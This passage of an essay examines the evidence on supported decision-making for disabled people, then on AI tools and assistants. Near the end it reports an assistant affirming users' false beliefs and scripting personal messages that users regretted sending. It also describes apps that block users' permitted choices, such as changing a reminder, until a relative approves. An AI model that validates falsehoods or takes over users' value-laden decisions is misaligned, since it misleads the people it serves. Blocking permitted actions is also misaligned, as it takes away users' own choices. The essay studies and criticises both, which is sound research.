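Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell also saw why good evidence would be hard to get. People are bad at predicting their own feelings, so a decision that matches what someone wants in March may not match what she wants in June. Some people also care more about how they reach a decision than about what they decide. But if evaluators looked only at the process, they would have to call the support a success even when the person thought the result had harmed her.

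The evidence on guardians was about as poor, so none of this favours guardianship. Researchers did not know how many Americans had a guardian. The usual estimate was 1.5 million, but the true number could have been between one and three million.

### What the evaluated pilots found

The main additions since then are pilots, in which an organisation finds people who want support, helps them set it up and reports what happened. In 2017 Latimier counted 25 pilots in 18 countries that aimed to put Article 12 into practice. Only four had a published independent evaluation. Latimier (2023) goes through all four in *Legal Capacity and Supported Decision-Making*.

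South Australia's Office of the Public Advocate ran a pilot from June 2011 to November 2012. It drew up 26 agreements in which a person with a disability, most often a brain injury or an intellectual disability, named someone to help with decisions about health, housing or daily life. The independent evaluator, Wallace, interviewed about half the participants and a quarter of the supporters. She reported that most participants had become more confident and skilled at making decisions, and that some relatives had begun to see them differently. Several participants were frustrated that the pilot excluded decisions about money, which they needed to carry out their plans.

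Wallace concluded that people using support could show that they no longer needed a guardian. The pilot provides little evidence for this. Its planners wanted 20 participants who would otherwise be under guardianship but got agreements with only three, partly because people with guardians often had no friend or relative to ask. They also turned away anyone who had experienced abuse or was in serious conflict with family or friends. This was a sensible precaution for a first attempt, but it excluded the people for whom support is riskiest.

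The state's health complaints commissioner tried a different approach in 2014 and 2015, training staff in disability services to help clients find supporters and work with them. It hoped for 24 clients, but only eight started and seven finished. Six of the eight said that their lives had improved, for example because they had more control or felt less anxious. One staff member said of a client the service had been looking after, "The wishes that he expressed were absolutely unknown to the service." But a member of the project's staff, rather than an evaluator, interviewed each client. Although the interviewer had never worked with that client, people may be reluctant to tell the project's own staff that it made no difference.

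Bizchut, an Israeli human rights organisation, worked with 22 people in and around Jerusalem for about a year. Eleven had intellectual disabilities, eight had psychosocial disabilities and three were autistic. Eighteen had guardians. Unlike the other pilots, Bizchut's matched each person with a stranger, either a volunteer or a staff member, who had trained for the role. Each pair met for an hour or two a week, about 30 times on average. The evaluators interviewed ten participants before and after the pilot and found that they understood decisions better and made more of them independently. Six began proceedings to remove their guardians, but one of the four people who had started without a guardian later acquired one.

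The before-and-after interviews make this the best designed of the four, but it had no comparison group. The ten participants each spent 30 sessions with a kind and attentive stranger, and might well have grown more confident even without help making decisions. Bizchut also chose people who wanted to become more independent. The evaluators compared participants' views with those of their guardians, but Latimier gives the number of guardians interviewed as six in one place and two in another, so the comparison is weak evidence.

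In a Massachusetts pilot, a disability rights law firm and a service provider called Nonotuck helped nine of the provider's clients choose two to ten supporters each. Participants had known all their supporters for at least three years. Between March 2015 and July 2016 they made 72 recorded decisions with support, of which 17 concerned medical or dental care, 15 money and 13 social life. The decisions included surgery, changing banks, having a child and replacing a supporter. The evaluators interviewed all nine participants and 15 supporters. Everyone was satisfied with the help and with the decisions, and nobody reported abuse. Defenders of the American statutes cite the absence of reported abuse, but nine people are too few to show much.

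Some parents admitted to the evaluators that they might have limited the options to ones they considered safe. Their sons and daughters could still be satisfied with a choice among those options.

The pilot also took 2,892 hours of staff time for preparation and the first year, or about 320 hours for each participant. Much of that time went into starting something new, so later participants should need less, but governments should not assume that support will be cheap. In the commissioner's pilot in South Australia, supporters reported giving three to ten hours a week, not counting project meetings.

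### Larger pilots with weaker evidence

Bulgaria's pilot was bigger than any of these. The Bulgarian Center for Not-for-Profit Law (BCNL) and three partners started it in October 2012, aiming to include at least 40 people with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems. According to Latimier, it involved 150 people by 2018, with relatives, friends and volunteers as supporters. About half of the signed agreements had no legal force. The project leader called these a "decoration of support", but thought signing them gave people confidence and made supporters feel responsible.

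Bulgaria's pilot is not among the four with independent evaluations. BCNL's *Cost Benefit Analysis of Supported Decision-Making* (2014) argued that support benefits disabled people and the wider economy, but acknowledged that data were scarce, the trial was short and the numbers were small. BCNL's *Advancing CRPD Article 12* made collecting evidence on quality of life a goal for the next phase. The partners drafted a law to replace guardianship, and more than 12,000 people signed a petition for it, but parliament had not passed it by the end of 2020. Bulgaria's experience is better evidence that organisations can offer support to a larger group and persuade the public of its value than that support improves people's lives.

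A pilot in Colombia worked with 36 people with intellectual or psychosocial disabilities. Their accounts reached the Ministry of Justice, and the pilot's staff helped draft the 2019 law that abolished guardianship. The pilot is probably the most successful anywhere at changing the law, but it provides much less evidence about whether the participants made decisions differently afterwards.

The Peruvian Society of People with Down Syndrome recruited 20 young people in two districts of Lima. The project leader told Latimier that two or three of them left because their parents complained that they were less obedient than before, or that they had started talking about living on their own or having a partner. Any evaluation that interviews only the people who finish may understate this kind of conflict, because those who drop out may include people whose wishes had begun to differ from their families'.

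Latimier draws a cautious conclusion from the four evaluations. All of them reported gains in confidence, but nobody in the pilots seems to have had a severe or profound disability, and few had psychosocial disabilities. In Massachusetts every participant could speak. So the pilots don't test the treaty's most ambitious claim, that support can work for everyone. The Australian pilots asked supporters to keep diaries of how decisions came about, but the supporters didn't. After the four evaluations, researchers still knew very little about what happens between a person and her supporter when a decision is being made.

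### How supporters behave

Other researchers have studied those conversations directly, outside the pilots. *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on adults with intellectual disabilities, their families and their paid staff. The reviewers screened 4,915 papers published since 2006 and kept 81. Sixty-nine were qualitative (using methods such as interviews and observation), seven were quantitative and five were both. Only 11 dealt explicitly with supported decision-making, and the reviewers called the topic under-researched and ill-defined.

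People with intellectual disabilities generally said that they wanted to make decisions and appreciated help, but that supporters sometimes underestimated them or pushed them towards particular choices. In one study, many older people had retired because their carers asked them to. Members of a Maltese self-advocacy group said carers encouraged them to do things the carers thought they would like, instead of things they had picked themselves.

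Relatives tended to judge a person's decisions by their own values and to redirect her if they thought a decision unsuitable, usually because they believed they knew her best and wanted to protect her. But they were also often her strongest advocates when staff tried to decide for her. In an Irish survey from 2018, adults who lived at home reported more opportunities to make their own decisions than those in residential care. People in residential care may have more severe disabilities, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the result is some evidence against the assumption that professionals respect people's choices more than families do.

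Paid staff talked more about neutrality than relatives did. Much of the evidence on paid staff comes from Christine Bigby, who co-wrote the La Trobe framework with Jacinta Douglas, and from Bigby's colleagues. In the studies Casey and colleagues cite, staff knew that they could sway a client, especially one who was attached to them. They also said that short staffing, lack of time and their employers' rules made support harder. Some assumed that people with severe intellectual disabilities could not choose, so they offered them no support and acted on their own view of what was best.

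Staff may not act as neutrally as they say they do. Charles Antaki and colleagues studied real conversations between staff and residents and found that staff often ignored the choices residents expressed, steered them to a particular answer, or offered a choice while already going ahead with something. An example of the last would be asking "Would you like to go swimming?" while packing the towels.

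In interviews, care professionals describe similar techniques as good support. For *Supported Decision-Making from Theory to Practice*, Harding and Taşcıoğlu (2018) interviewed 15 disabled people, six of their supporters and 25 care professionals in England and Wales. The professionals said they helped with everyday choices by asking closed questions with few options, working out pros and cons with the person, and setting up routines that helped people carry out their decisions.

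One of them, a brain injury case manager called Adrian in the article, described a man who wanted to shower but always put it off. When staff asked whether it was time, he said "later", and when they told him to go, he argued. So they waited near the bathroom and, as he walked past, asked whether he wanted the green shower gel or the blue. He would say "blue" and have his shower. Adrian thought this met the man's own goals, which he couldn't reach without it. That is a good defence if the man had said he wanted to shower regularly. But the question doesn't allow for days when he doesn't want to, and staff could use the same trick on someone who had never wanted a shower at all. An observer with a recording would see what Antaki saw, staff offering a choice about something they had already settled.

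Julia, who managed a care home, told the researchers about a resident who answered "no" to every offer, including food and drink. Her staff stopped asking "Do you want to?" and began saying "Come on, we're going to". He still refused sometimes, which makes this case easier to defend because it shows that he could influence what happened. If he had never refused again, Julia would have had more reason to worry.

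Harding and Taşcıoğlu also found that support shrinks as decisions get harder. Disabled people described plenty of help with food, clothes and activities, less with housing and work, and the least with money, health care and legal matters such as wills, where they wanted more. The researchers partly blame English law, under which people should get help to decide, for giving little guidance on how to provide that help. The Massachusetts figures suggest that this pattern isn't inevitable, since medical and financial decisions were the two largest groups there.

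These interviews probably make support look better than it is. All the disabled participants could consent to the research and had some speech, and a supporter was in the room for 12 of the 15 interviews with them. The professionals had volunteered to talk about their own work.

Nobody knows how often supporters steer people or limit their choices. Enough qualitative studies have found this in families and services, in several countries, to show that it is a normal hazard of support rather than a rare abuse. But their samples are small and were not chosen to be representative. Counting the papers that mention steering would show only how often researchers found it worth writing about.

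More recent work has mostly described people's experiences. For *Supported Decision-Making with Adults with Intellectual Disabilities*, Casey (2024) ran focus groups in Ireland and turned the results into recommendations for a guide. She also surveyed carers about the pandemic, when restrictions made it hard for them to support people's decisions. A later review of 33 articles, *Decision making by people with intellectual disabilities*, still found limited understanding of the experiences of people and their supporters. This evidence is useful for training supporters, who need to know how steering happens more than how often it does.

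### The nearest randomised evidence

The strongest study in the field tested help with writing psychiatric advance directives, which people use to plan for a future mental health crisis. The trial's protocol, *Psychiatric advance directives for people living with schizophrenia*, called for 400 participants at seven hospitals in Lyon, Marseille and Paris. Participants had to have schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, to have had a compulsory admission in the past year, and to be able to consent to the research.

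Researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One group could write a directive with a peer worker, someone with experience of mental illness who had trained to help people write directives. They could also name a healthcare agent to speak for them, and share the directive with the agent and their psychiatrist. The other group received the usual care. Interviewers met everyone again after six and twelve months.

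Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, reported that 27 per cent of people offered a directive had a compulsory admission within the year, compared with 40 per cent of the others. That is about one fewer person for every eight offered the help, a large effect for a modest intervention. The overall rate of admission did not differ significantly between the groups, so the directives seem to have changed how people entered hospital more than whether they did. People offered a directive also scored higher on empowerment and recovery, though not on quality of life.

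The trial's relevance to Article 12 is open to argument. *Facilitation of Psychiatric Advance Directives by peer-workers* (Tinland, Loubiere and Mougeot, 2022) presents it as a way to put the treaty into practice. The peer worker does much of what a supporter does, explaining the options and helping someone put her wishes into words. The main outcome is also relevant because the UN Committee opposes forced psychiatric treatment, although by that standard a rate of 27 per cent is still far too high.

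But a trained helper gave the support at a calm moment, to people who could already consent. The trial provides no evidence about people with dementia or intellectual disabilities, or about relatives who help with every decision for decades. The directives were also meant to take effect when the writer lost mental capacity, a trigger that the Committee rejects. And because the comparison group got neither a peer worker nor a directive, the trial can't show which of them helped. A psychiatrist who has read a patient's crisis plan may handle the next crisis better, a benefit that has little to do with supported decision-making.

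The trial also doesn't show whose wishes the documents expressed. A well-meaning peer worker who had suffered in hospital might nudge people towards refusing to go there, and compulsory admissions could fall without anyone noticing this influence.

### Measuring undue influence

No study in this literature has measured how often supporters exert undue influence. Nor has anyone followed a large group for long enough to learn whether supported decisions match people's wishes, or compared supported decisions with guardians' decisions in similar cases. In 2013, Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell suggested making that comparison by giving a guardian the facts of real decisions that people had made with support, then seeing whether the guardian chose differently. This would be fairly cheap and would show how much it matters who decides. It wouldn't show whether the supporter had pushed the person, because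 the supporter would already have shaped the case the guardian was given.

To study undue influence, researchers would need to know what someone wanted before the supporter got involved. Suppose Ruth is about to decide where to live, with Helen as her supporter. An independent interviewer sees Ruth alone and asks what she wants, then sees Helen alone and asks what she hopes Ruth will choose. Ruth and Helen record their conversations. The interviewer asks Ruth again after the decision, on another day and without Helen, and once more after six months.

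If Ruth moves towards Helen's preference, Helen may have pressured her or may have pointed out something true about the rent. To tell how much of the change comes from Helen in particular, researchers could randomly assign participants to discuss the decision with either a relative or a trained volunteer who, like Bizchut's supporters, has no stake in it. Good information should influence both groups. If people who talk to their relatives move further towards what those relatives want, the difference measures how much the relatives steer them.

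Steering isn't always undue, so someone would also need to judge when it is. A panel that included people with disabilities could do this by listening to the recordings without knowing what the person finally chose. The panel should apply more than one stated legal test, because overbearing a person's will is different from closing down discussion, and the rate of undue steering would depend on which of these counts as undue under the law.

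The study would have to be much larger than any pilot so far. If 5 per cent of supported people experienced undue influence, researchers would need a random sample of about 460 to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. Volunteers recruited by an organisation that believes in support would not be a random sample. Ireland's register of co-decision-making agreements might be a starting point, although it omits the lighter assistance agreements and all informal help.

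Even then the result would probably be too low. Supporters who know that someone is recording will behave better, and the worst ones will refuse to take part or persuade the person to refuse. Researchers would also have to tell participants in advance that they would act on any threat they heard, which would put off some of the people they most needed to reach. A cheaper option is to randomise a safeguard. For example, researchers could give half of the people who sign new agreements regular time alone with an independent advocate, then compare how many in each group change or end the arrangement within two years.

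These designs fail for people who can't tell an interviewer what they want. In such cases, researchers could ask two people who know the person well to interpret the same behaviour separately, and record how often they agree. Agreement wouldn't prove that they were right, since a mother and a care worker may make the same mistake. But frequent disagreement would mean that the person's decision depends on which of them is the supporter.

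## AI tools used by people with cognitive disabilities

Human support takes a lot of time, and many isolated people have nobody to ask. An AI assistant is a conversational system that advises, drafts or acts for its user. It usually runs on a large language model, which is software trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. Assistants are cheap, and Ruth could consult one at three in the morning. It is less clear whether an assistant could do Helen's or Dan's job.

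Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied how 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment used AI tools. About half had asked a tool medical questions. Twenty-eight used health management apps, 15 did memory or reasoning exercises through dialogue, and 12 used chatbots for company. Some of the tools relied heavily on language models, while others combined them with fixed rules.

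### A supporter's work, task by task

Suppose Ruth photographs her lease and asks an assistant to put it into plain words. Language models do this well enough to be useful, and she doesn't have to wait until someone is free to help. But the summary might leave out the clause that makes a twelve-month lease hard to end early, and Ruth would have trouble noticing because she couldn't follow the original. Helen might leave the clause out too. Dan could guard against either omission by reading the lease himself and asking Ruth what she thinks it says.

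These tools are probably best suited to helping people remember, since a reminder to pay the rent needs little judgement. Some also help people remember for themselves. A 72-year-old man told Meng and colleagues that when he lost his medicine, his app asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he gradually recalled where the medicine was. An assistant that stores months of conversation could also preserve evidence for anyone who later had to interpret Ruth's wishes. But people can become guarded when their conversations are stored. Another man, whose app displayed a notice that it was recording him, said, "I don't dare to say everything."

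An assistant has one clear advantage over Helen in setting out options, because Helen wants her spare room back and the assistant has no such interest. It could give Ruth a longer list of places to live than Helen would. But Ruth can't see what the list omits, and the assistant has only what she has typed to go on. She found out that she wanted quiet, and enough light for her seedlings, by spending weekends away from home. An assistant could suggest those weekends, but somebody else would have to arrange them.

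Researchers in Bordeaux have tested software for this exploratory stage. *Technologies to support self-determination for people with intellectual disability and ASD* (Laronze, Landuran and N'Kaoua, 2025) describes their program, "It's my life! I choose it". It first explains what a choice is and which things people can't choose. Users then answer questions about their past and present, think about which values matter to them, set out and rank what they would like in housing, work, relationships and leisure, and list what each plan would require. After using it, adults with Down syndrome described fuller plans for their lives and reported higher self-esteem, less worry and a stronger sense of directing their own lives, particularly in their relationships. These are before-and-after comparisons, so attention from the researchers may explain part of the gain, as it may in the Israeli pilot.

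The same group adapted a home assistance system for people with intellectual disabilities, this time running a trial with a comparison group. Sensors in the home monitored the front door and electrical appliances, and a tablet provided reminders, simplified email and news of social events. Over six months, people with the system improved more on average in home skills, self-determination and quality of life than people who played games on a tablet. This is the best evidence here that a digital tool can help people run their own lives, although it comes from the system's developers. Neither tool was a generative AI system, and neither trial tested whether a particular decision matched what the person wanted.

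For decades, people who don't speak have communicated choices by pressing pictures on a device that says the words aloud. A language model can also turn a few words into a full letter, which creates a new risk that it will guess the meaning wrong. If Ruth types "flat no too noisy", an assistant could write a polite letter withdrawing her application, when she meant to ask the agent about a quieter flat in the same block. Because the letter is fluent, the agent would have no reason to suspect that software had guessed. Reading the letter back to Ruth in short sentences before she sends it would catch most such mistakes.

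This check doesn't work for someone like Ellie, who doesn't use words. A tool would have to interpret her behaviour. *Rights of persons with disabilities* (Quinn, 2021), a report to the UN Human Rights Council, warns that software for reading emotions may misinterpret the faces of autistic people and people who have had strokes. Ellie's sister and support staff can explain how they learned that she hates cars. A tool trained mostly on other people's faces would lack that experience of her, so it would be least reliable for the people who most need an interpreter.

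Mistakes do the most harm when a decision is carried out. An assistant with access to Ruth's bank account could set up the rent payment without waiting for Dan's weekly visit. If it set up the wrong payment, the money would be gone and Ruth would still owe the rent. The makers of the tools that Meng and colleagues studied tended to address this risk by requiring another person to approve the action.

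### Five ways the tools protect people

Meng and colleagues used the interviews to identify five mechanisms that shape what users can do. The right-hand column gives complaints from people with mild impairment.

| Mechanism | What happens | A complaint |
|---|---|---|
| AI Capability Constraint | The tool gives only general advice, or refers the user to a doctor | It withholds even a rough idea of what might be wrong |
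| Human Oversight Embedding | A relative or doctor must confirm an action, or receives the user's data | People need approval for things they can decide themselves |
| Cognitive Engagement Maintenance | The tool prompts the user to recall or work out the answer | The questions go on when the user is tired |
| Human–AI Relationship Regulation | The tool cuts long chats short and suggests other company | Talking to the tool is easier than talking to people |
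| Risk Transparency and Control | Notices warn of recording or risk, and relatives may manage the settings | The notice is unsettling because its meaning is unclear |

Only the third mechanism, prompting, directly helps people think. The other four reduce risk by limiting what the tool will say or what the user can do. Users often liked these limits. A man who had asked about his dizziness trusted his app more because it told him to contact a doctor instead of offering a diagnosis. Doctors and relatives liked the limits more consistently, and one doctor valued human checks because "at least doctors are accountable".

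The man who trusted his app's caution also resented having to consult his family about matters he could settle alone. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. Almost everyone with mild impairment described a similar conflict. One woman said that tasks she could once finish alone now took many steps and involved other people, which made the accessibility features a barrier.

The clearest case is a man of 60 with mild impairment who wanted to change the time of a reminder. The app required family confirmation, and he could not continue until a second person's face was in front of the camera. Even an Irish co-decision-maker can object only if they foresee serious harm, but this app let a relative block a change to a reminder. No court was involved, as with the landlord who insists on a relative's countersignature.

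Makers of these tools can reply that a wrong reminder might mean a missed dose of heart medicine. That is a good reason to message the daughter when her father changes the reminder time, so that she can ring him and ask why, but a weaker reason to stop him from changing it. The case for a lock would be stronger if he had asked for one himself, knowing that he sometimes changes settings in the evening and regrets it in the morning.

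Companion chatbots raise a similar problem. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions*, a guide to supporting people with intellectual disabilities and autism, lists risks including trouble detecting errors, susceptibility to manipulation, dependency and a reduced desire for other relationships. It advises caregivers to use the chatbot with the person and to talk about boundaries such as time limits. Joint use is sensible for the first few sessions, but if it becomes permanent, the person loses a place to say things her caregivers won't hear, including things about them.

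### Why complaints stop as impairment gets worse

Meng and colleagues conclude that protections which help people with severe impairment can restrict people with mild impairment. The claim about mild impairment rests on what users themselves said, but the claim about severe impairment has much weaker support, because it comes from caregivers, whom the protections put in charge. Caregivers spoke for all 11 people with severe impairment and for three of the 12 with moderate impairment. About half of these caregivers were doctors, who mostly saw the person in a clinic, and the rest were relatives.

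Meng and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They drew conclusions about feelings only from the 31 people they interviewed directly, and they warn that the absence of complaints doesn't show that the tools suit people with severe impairment. People with severe impairment used the tools less often and for simpler things, such as checking a reminder, and their caregivers did more for them. One caregiver said of a man who couldn't manage the steps, "We basically click for him, and he just follows." Another said that when a patient didn't understand the options, caregivers chose for him and told him what to do. These are substitute decisions, although the app's log would show the user pressing the buttons.

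One man's account suggests that tolerance of limited information can be real. He had moderate impairment and said he would have been quite angry at receiving so little information earlier in his illness, but now that he felt himself slowing down, he found the limited version "just right for me". He could compare the two periods himself, whereas a caregiver's remark that a woman "just does whatever she's told" describes obedience.

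Meng and colleagues want tools to adjust as people change. A tool might give more direct guidance when someone answers slowly or seems confused, and relax human checks when someone consistently shows sound judgement on smaller decisions. This would help the tired man whose app kept asking him questions. But using such adjustments to decide who needs a relative's approval amounts to a continuous test of mental capacity, which users may not know they are taking. Someone must also define "sound judgement", and defining it as choosing what the designers think wise would repeat the outcome approach.

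Their other proposal fits supported decision-making better. It would let users learn which decisions trigger a check and why, say how much they want caregivers involved, and mark decisions they consider their own. Ruth might mark reminders and everyday shopping as her own and ask for a prompt to ring Dan before she signs anything. These choices resemble the list of areas in a support agreement and need the same precautions.

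### How language models depict people with intellectual disabilities

A tool may also steer people through ideas about disability that its model learned from its training text. In *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities*, Coffey, Krahn and colleagues (2026) had five widely used models generate 25,000 short stories about everyday situations such as crossing a street, shopping, playing a sport or doing a job. Half were about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no specified diagnosis, according to Disability Scoop's news report *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate*. The researchers then used one of the models, GPT-4-Turbo, to rate the stories for signs of bias.

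All five models produced the same pattern. Characters with intellectual disabilities had more supervision, less autonomy and less part in decisions. They tended to be younger, and the stories often presented them as inspiring while showing hesitation about including them. *Is AI Fair?* (2026), an announcement by Special Olympics, which led the research, reports that in some comparisons stories about them were more than 100 times as likely to have a paternalistic tone. The ratio may be that large partly because stories about other adults rarely have this tone, so it doesn't show how common the tone was in stories about people with intellectual disabilities.

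The finding is fairly convincing because it was consistent across five models, but it has limits. GPT-4-Turbo may apply the same stereotypes when it rates stories as when it writes them, and it is now an old model. Many people with intellectual disabilities do live with a lot of supervision, so only a comparison with real lives could distinguish stereotypes from accurate descriptions. The stories also don't show how a model would answer someone who asked for help with a lease.

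Accuracy on average would be a weak defence anyway, because a model that gives Ruth advice suited to the typical person with her diagnosis repeats the error of the status approach. Researchers could test for this by sending a model the same question about renting a flat a thousand times, adding "I have an intellectual disability" to half of them, and comparing the answers. Plainer language in response to the added sentence would be welcome, but fewer flats or more advice to ask her family first would show that the bias in the stories also affects advice on real decisions. Until someone does this, Ruth may do better to ask for short sentences and leave out her diagnosis.

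### Whether a tool can be a supporter in law

None of the laws described so far provides for a non-human supporter. Texas and Ireland both require the supporter to be an adult, which excludes software, and Colombia's notarised agreements also seem to require parties who can consent. Software can't owe the loyalty that Texas requires of supporters, and removing it after a complaint, as an Irish court can remove a human assistant, wouldn't compensate anyone.

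The company that runs the tool is a more plausible supporter, since it can sign contracts and be sued. But it isn't an adult either, and a company that sells Ruth a subscription has much the same conflict of interest as the service providers that Alaska and Ireland exclude.

An AI tool can provide support without being a supporter. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities counts a bank's plain-language explanation of its accounts as support for exercising legal capacity, and an assistant that puts the bank's letter into plain words provides the same kind of support. A person with a cognitive disability needs nobody's permission to use such an assistant, and their decision is as valid as it would be if they had used a dictionary.

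Ruth seems to have little to gain from having her assistant recognised as a supporter. Kohn complains that the American statutes mostly benefit supporters and banks, and this would be even more true of software. If Nevada's immunity extended to AI assistants, a bank could act on a garbled message from Ruth's assistant and she might have no claim against the bank. People with no friends or relatives to ask have the best argument for recognition, but they would gain more if banks and clinics were barred from turning customers away for using an assistant, and if governments paid for human supporters.

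Legal recognition matters most for someone in Bach and Kerzner's supported status, such as a woman who depends on her sister to interpret her behaviour. An AI tool shouldn't take the sister's place, because nobody could question it about how it reached its interpretation the way a tribunal could question the sister. The sister might reasonably use a tool, for instance to search old messages for what the woman enjoyed, but she should say so and give the interpretation as her own, so that others can challenge her on it.

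### What UN bodies have said

Gerard Quinn's December 2021 report as the UN's Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities predates the wide use of chatbots. It mostly concerns AI that other people use on disabled people, such as software that screens job applicants or sets insurance premiums. Quinn connects Article 12 with AI through consent, which must be "informed, real, transparent, effective and never assumed", and he thinks autonomy is at stake when software profiles people without their knowledge. A tool that adjusts its restrictions by tracking how slowly someone answers would raise that concern.

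Quinn also warns that service providers could use AI to reduce or eliminate human carers, which could seriously harm disabled people's mental health and leave them more isolated. The low cost that makes an assistant attractive to Ruth also makes it attractive to whoever pays for Dan's support. Quinn asks governments to consider a moratorium on the systems most likely to discriminate, possibly including emotion recognition, and suggests that the UN Committee write a general comment on AI. He doesn't discuss whether AI could support someone's decisions.

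The United Nations' *Leaving no one behind* (2025), a background note for a meeting of the states that have joined the treaty, gives a more positive account. It says AI can help people with cognitive disabilities "by offering personalized support for daily tasks". It cites research for several other examples, including a wheelchair that users steer with facial expressions, but none for this one. The note acknowledges that statistics and evidence-based studies are scarce. It recommends that governments set accessibility standards, subsidise essential AI tools for people who can't afford them and teach people with disabilities how to use AI.

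The note cites many articles of the treaty but not Article 12, so it treats AI as equipment, like a wheelchair or a screen reader. That may be enough for a speech device. But for a tool that summarises a lease or asks for a daughter's approval, the note leaves out the part of the treaty that covers who decides and which safeguards apply. The general comment that Quinn suggested would be a natural place to address this.

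### Something other than independence

Developers usually describe the aim of assistive technology as independence, meaning that people can do things without help. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, think this is the wrong aim. They analysed 90 papers from 2011 to 2025 on technology and disabled people's social lives, and found that researchers tended to equate autonomy with independence. Yet the disabled people in these papers often wanted to do things with others, and sometimes found independence lonely or exhausting.

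They propose "relational sovereignty", the recognised power to decide when to do something alone, when to do it with others, and on what terms. A designer should therefore ask "Do they get to decide?" before "Can they do it?" On their account, dependence means living on terms someone else has imposed, which can happen as easily to a person alone with a machine as to one with a carer.

This distinguishes cases that look the same when the aim is independence. If a disability service ends Dan's visits and gives Ruth an app, she does more by herself and may look like a success, but she didn't choose to end the visits. If she can use the app and still asks Dan to go through the lease with her because she enjoys his company, she is less independent but has more control. The man who couldn't change his reminder was getting help from his family on terms that a software company had set.

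The proposal has the same difficulty as letting people choose what sort of supporter they want, because choosing how to be helped is itself a decision. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to make that decision, and her daughter will then decide how much her mother does with the tablet and how much with other people. Jang and colleagues' question still helps the daughter consider what her mother used to prefer. A woman who always did the crossword with her husband may not want an app that encourages her to finish it alone.

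## Applying the safeguards to general AI assistants

Most people who use AI assistants have no cognitive disability, and nobody disputes their legal right to make their own decisions. Many of them still ask an assistant what to do about a job, a symptom or a partner, some of them several times a day. Disabled people and their supporters have spent decades working out how someone can rely heavily on a helper and still make her own decisions. The safeguards they developed may also be useful to other people, depending on what goes wrong when people rely on an assistant.

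### What 1.5 million conversations showed

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort what the user believes, values or does.

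They distinguished three kinds of distortion potential. A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could give the user false beliefs, for example because Claude agrees with a man that his neighbours are spying on him. It has value judgment distortion potential if the user lets Claude decide a moral question, such as whether the user's partner is a bad person. It has action distortion potential if the user lets Claude decide something that depends on the user's own values, such as the wording of a break-up message.

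To protect users' privacy, software rather than people read the conversations. One Claude model set aside those with no obvious relevance, such as requests for code, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The second model also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user writing that he regretted what he had sent. In the table, the first three columns of figures come from Anthropic's summary of the study and the last from the paper.

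| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

Severe cases were rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The rates varied by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did roughly 5 per cent of those on health and on society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use, the figure was below 1 per cent. A chart in Anthropic's summary gives slightly higher figures for the personal topics, including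 9.5 per cent for relationships, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations flagged as having moderate or severe potential had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The share was below average when users had apparently acted or judged against their own values, but above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. This makes sense, because someone who still believes a conspiracy theory would appreciate the conversation that led them to it.

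Anthropic was studying its own product, with its own models as judges, and employed two of the four authors. The company has an interest in low rates, although it also published the awkward finding about approval. *Who's in Charge?* is listed in the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, but outsiders can't check the private conversations it analysed. The researchers did publish their rating instructions so that others could test other assistants.

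The check on the ratings was also looser than it sounds. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The first step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

Most importantly, a conversation with the potential for harm may not cause any. Someone may ask Claude whether his boss is a narcissist, get a confident yes, and then forget about it. The researchers saw each conversation on its own and usually couldn't tell what the user valued or did next. This also means the figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who regret a message don't always go back and tell the assistant.

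### Why deference doesn't count as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Deferring to someone is not part of this definition. In their example, a doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about his illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether it happens depends on whether the doctor acts in line with what the patient considers good for himself.

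Losing a skill isn't a problem in itself either. Few people can still navigate by the stars, but a driver with a satnav gets where she wants to go. Advocates of supported decision-making see help with a lease in much the same way.

The measurements don't quite follow the definition, because the researchers couldn't observe what users valued and had to rely on how much users handed over to the assistant. A conversation has severe action distortion potential when the user "outsources many decisions and actions across domains". Ruth, who chose her flat with months of help from her sister Helen and her support worker Dan, might score badly on this scale, although she got the flat she wanted. The scale is useful for finding conversations that deserve a closer look, but it would be harmful as a target, because a developer could lower the score by making its assistant less helpful to people who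 need a lot of help.

### A scripted message under three legal tests

In the study, users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were dating. Claude wrote the full messages, including emojis, and added instructions to wait three or four hours before sending and estimates of the chance of success. In a group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or helped them write. Many regretted it immediately, and some wrote, "It wasn't me."

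Suppose Tom, who has no disability, quarrels with his girlfriend Ana and wants to apologise. He pastes her last message into an assistant and asks what to reply. The assistant writes a four-sentence reply in a cool tone and advises him to send it at six o'clock. He does, and Ana leaves him.

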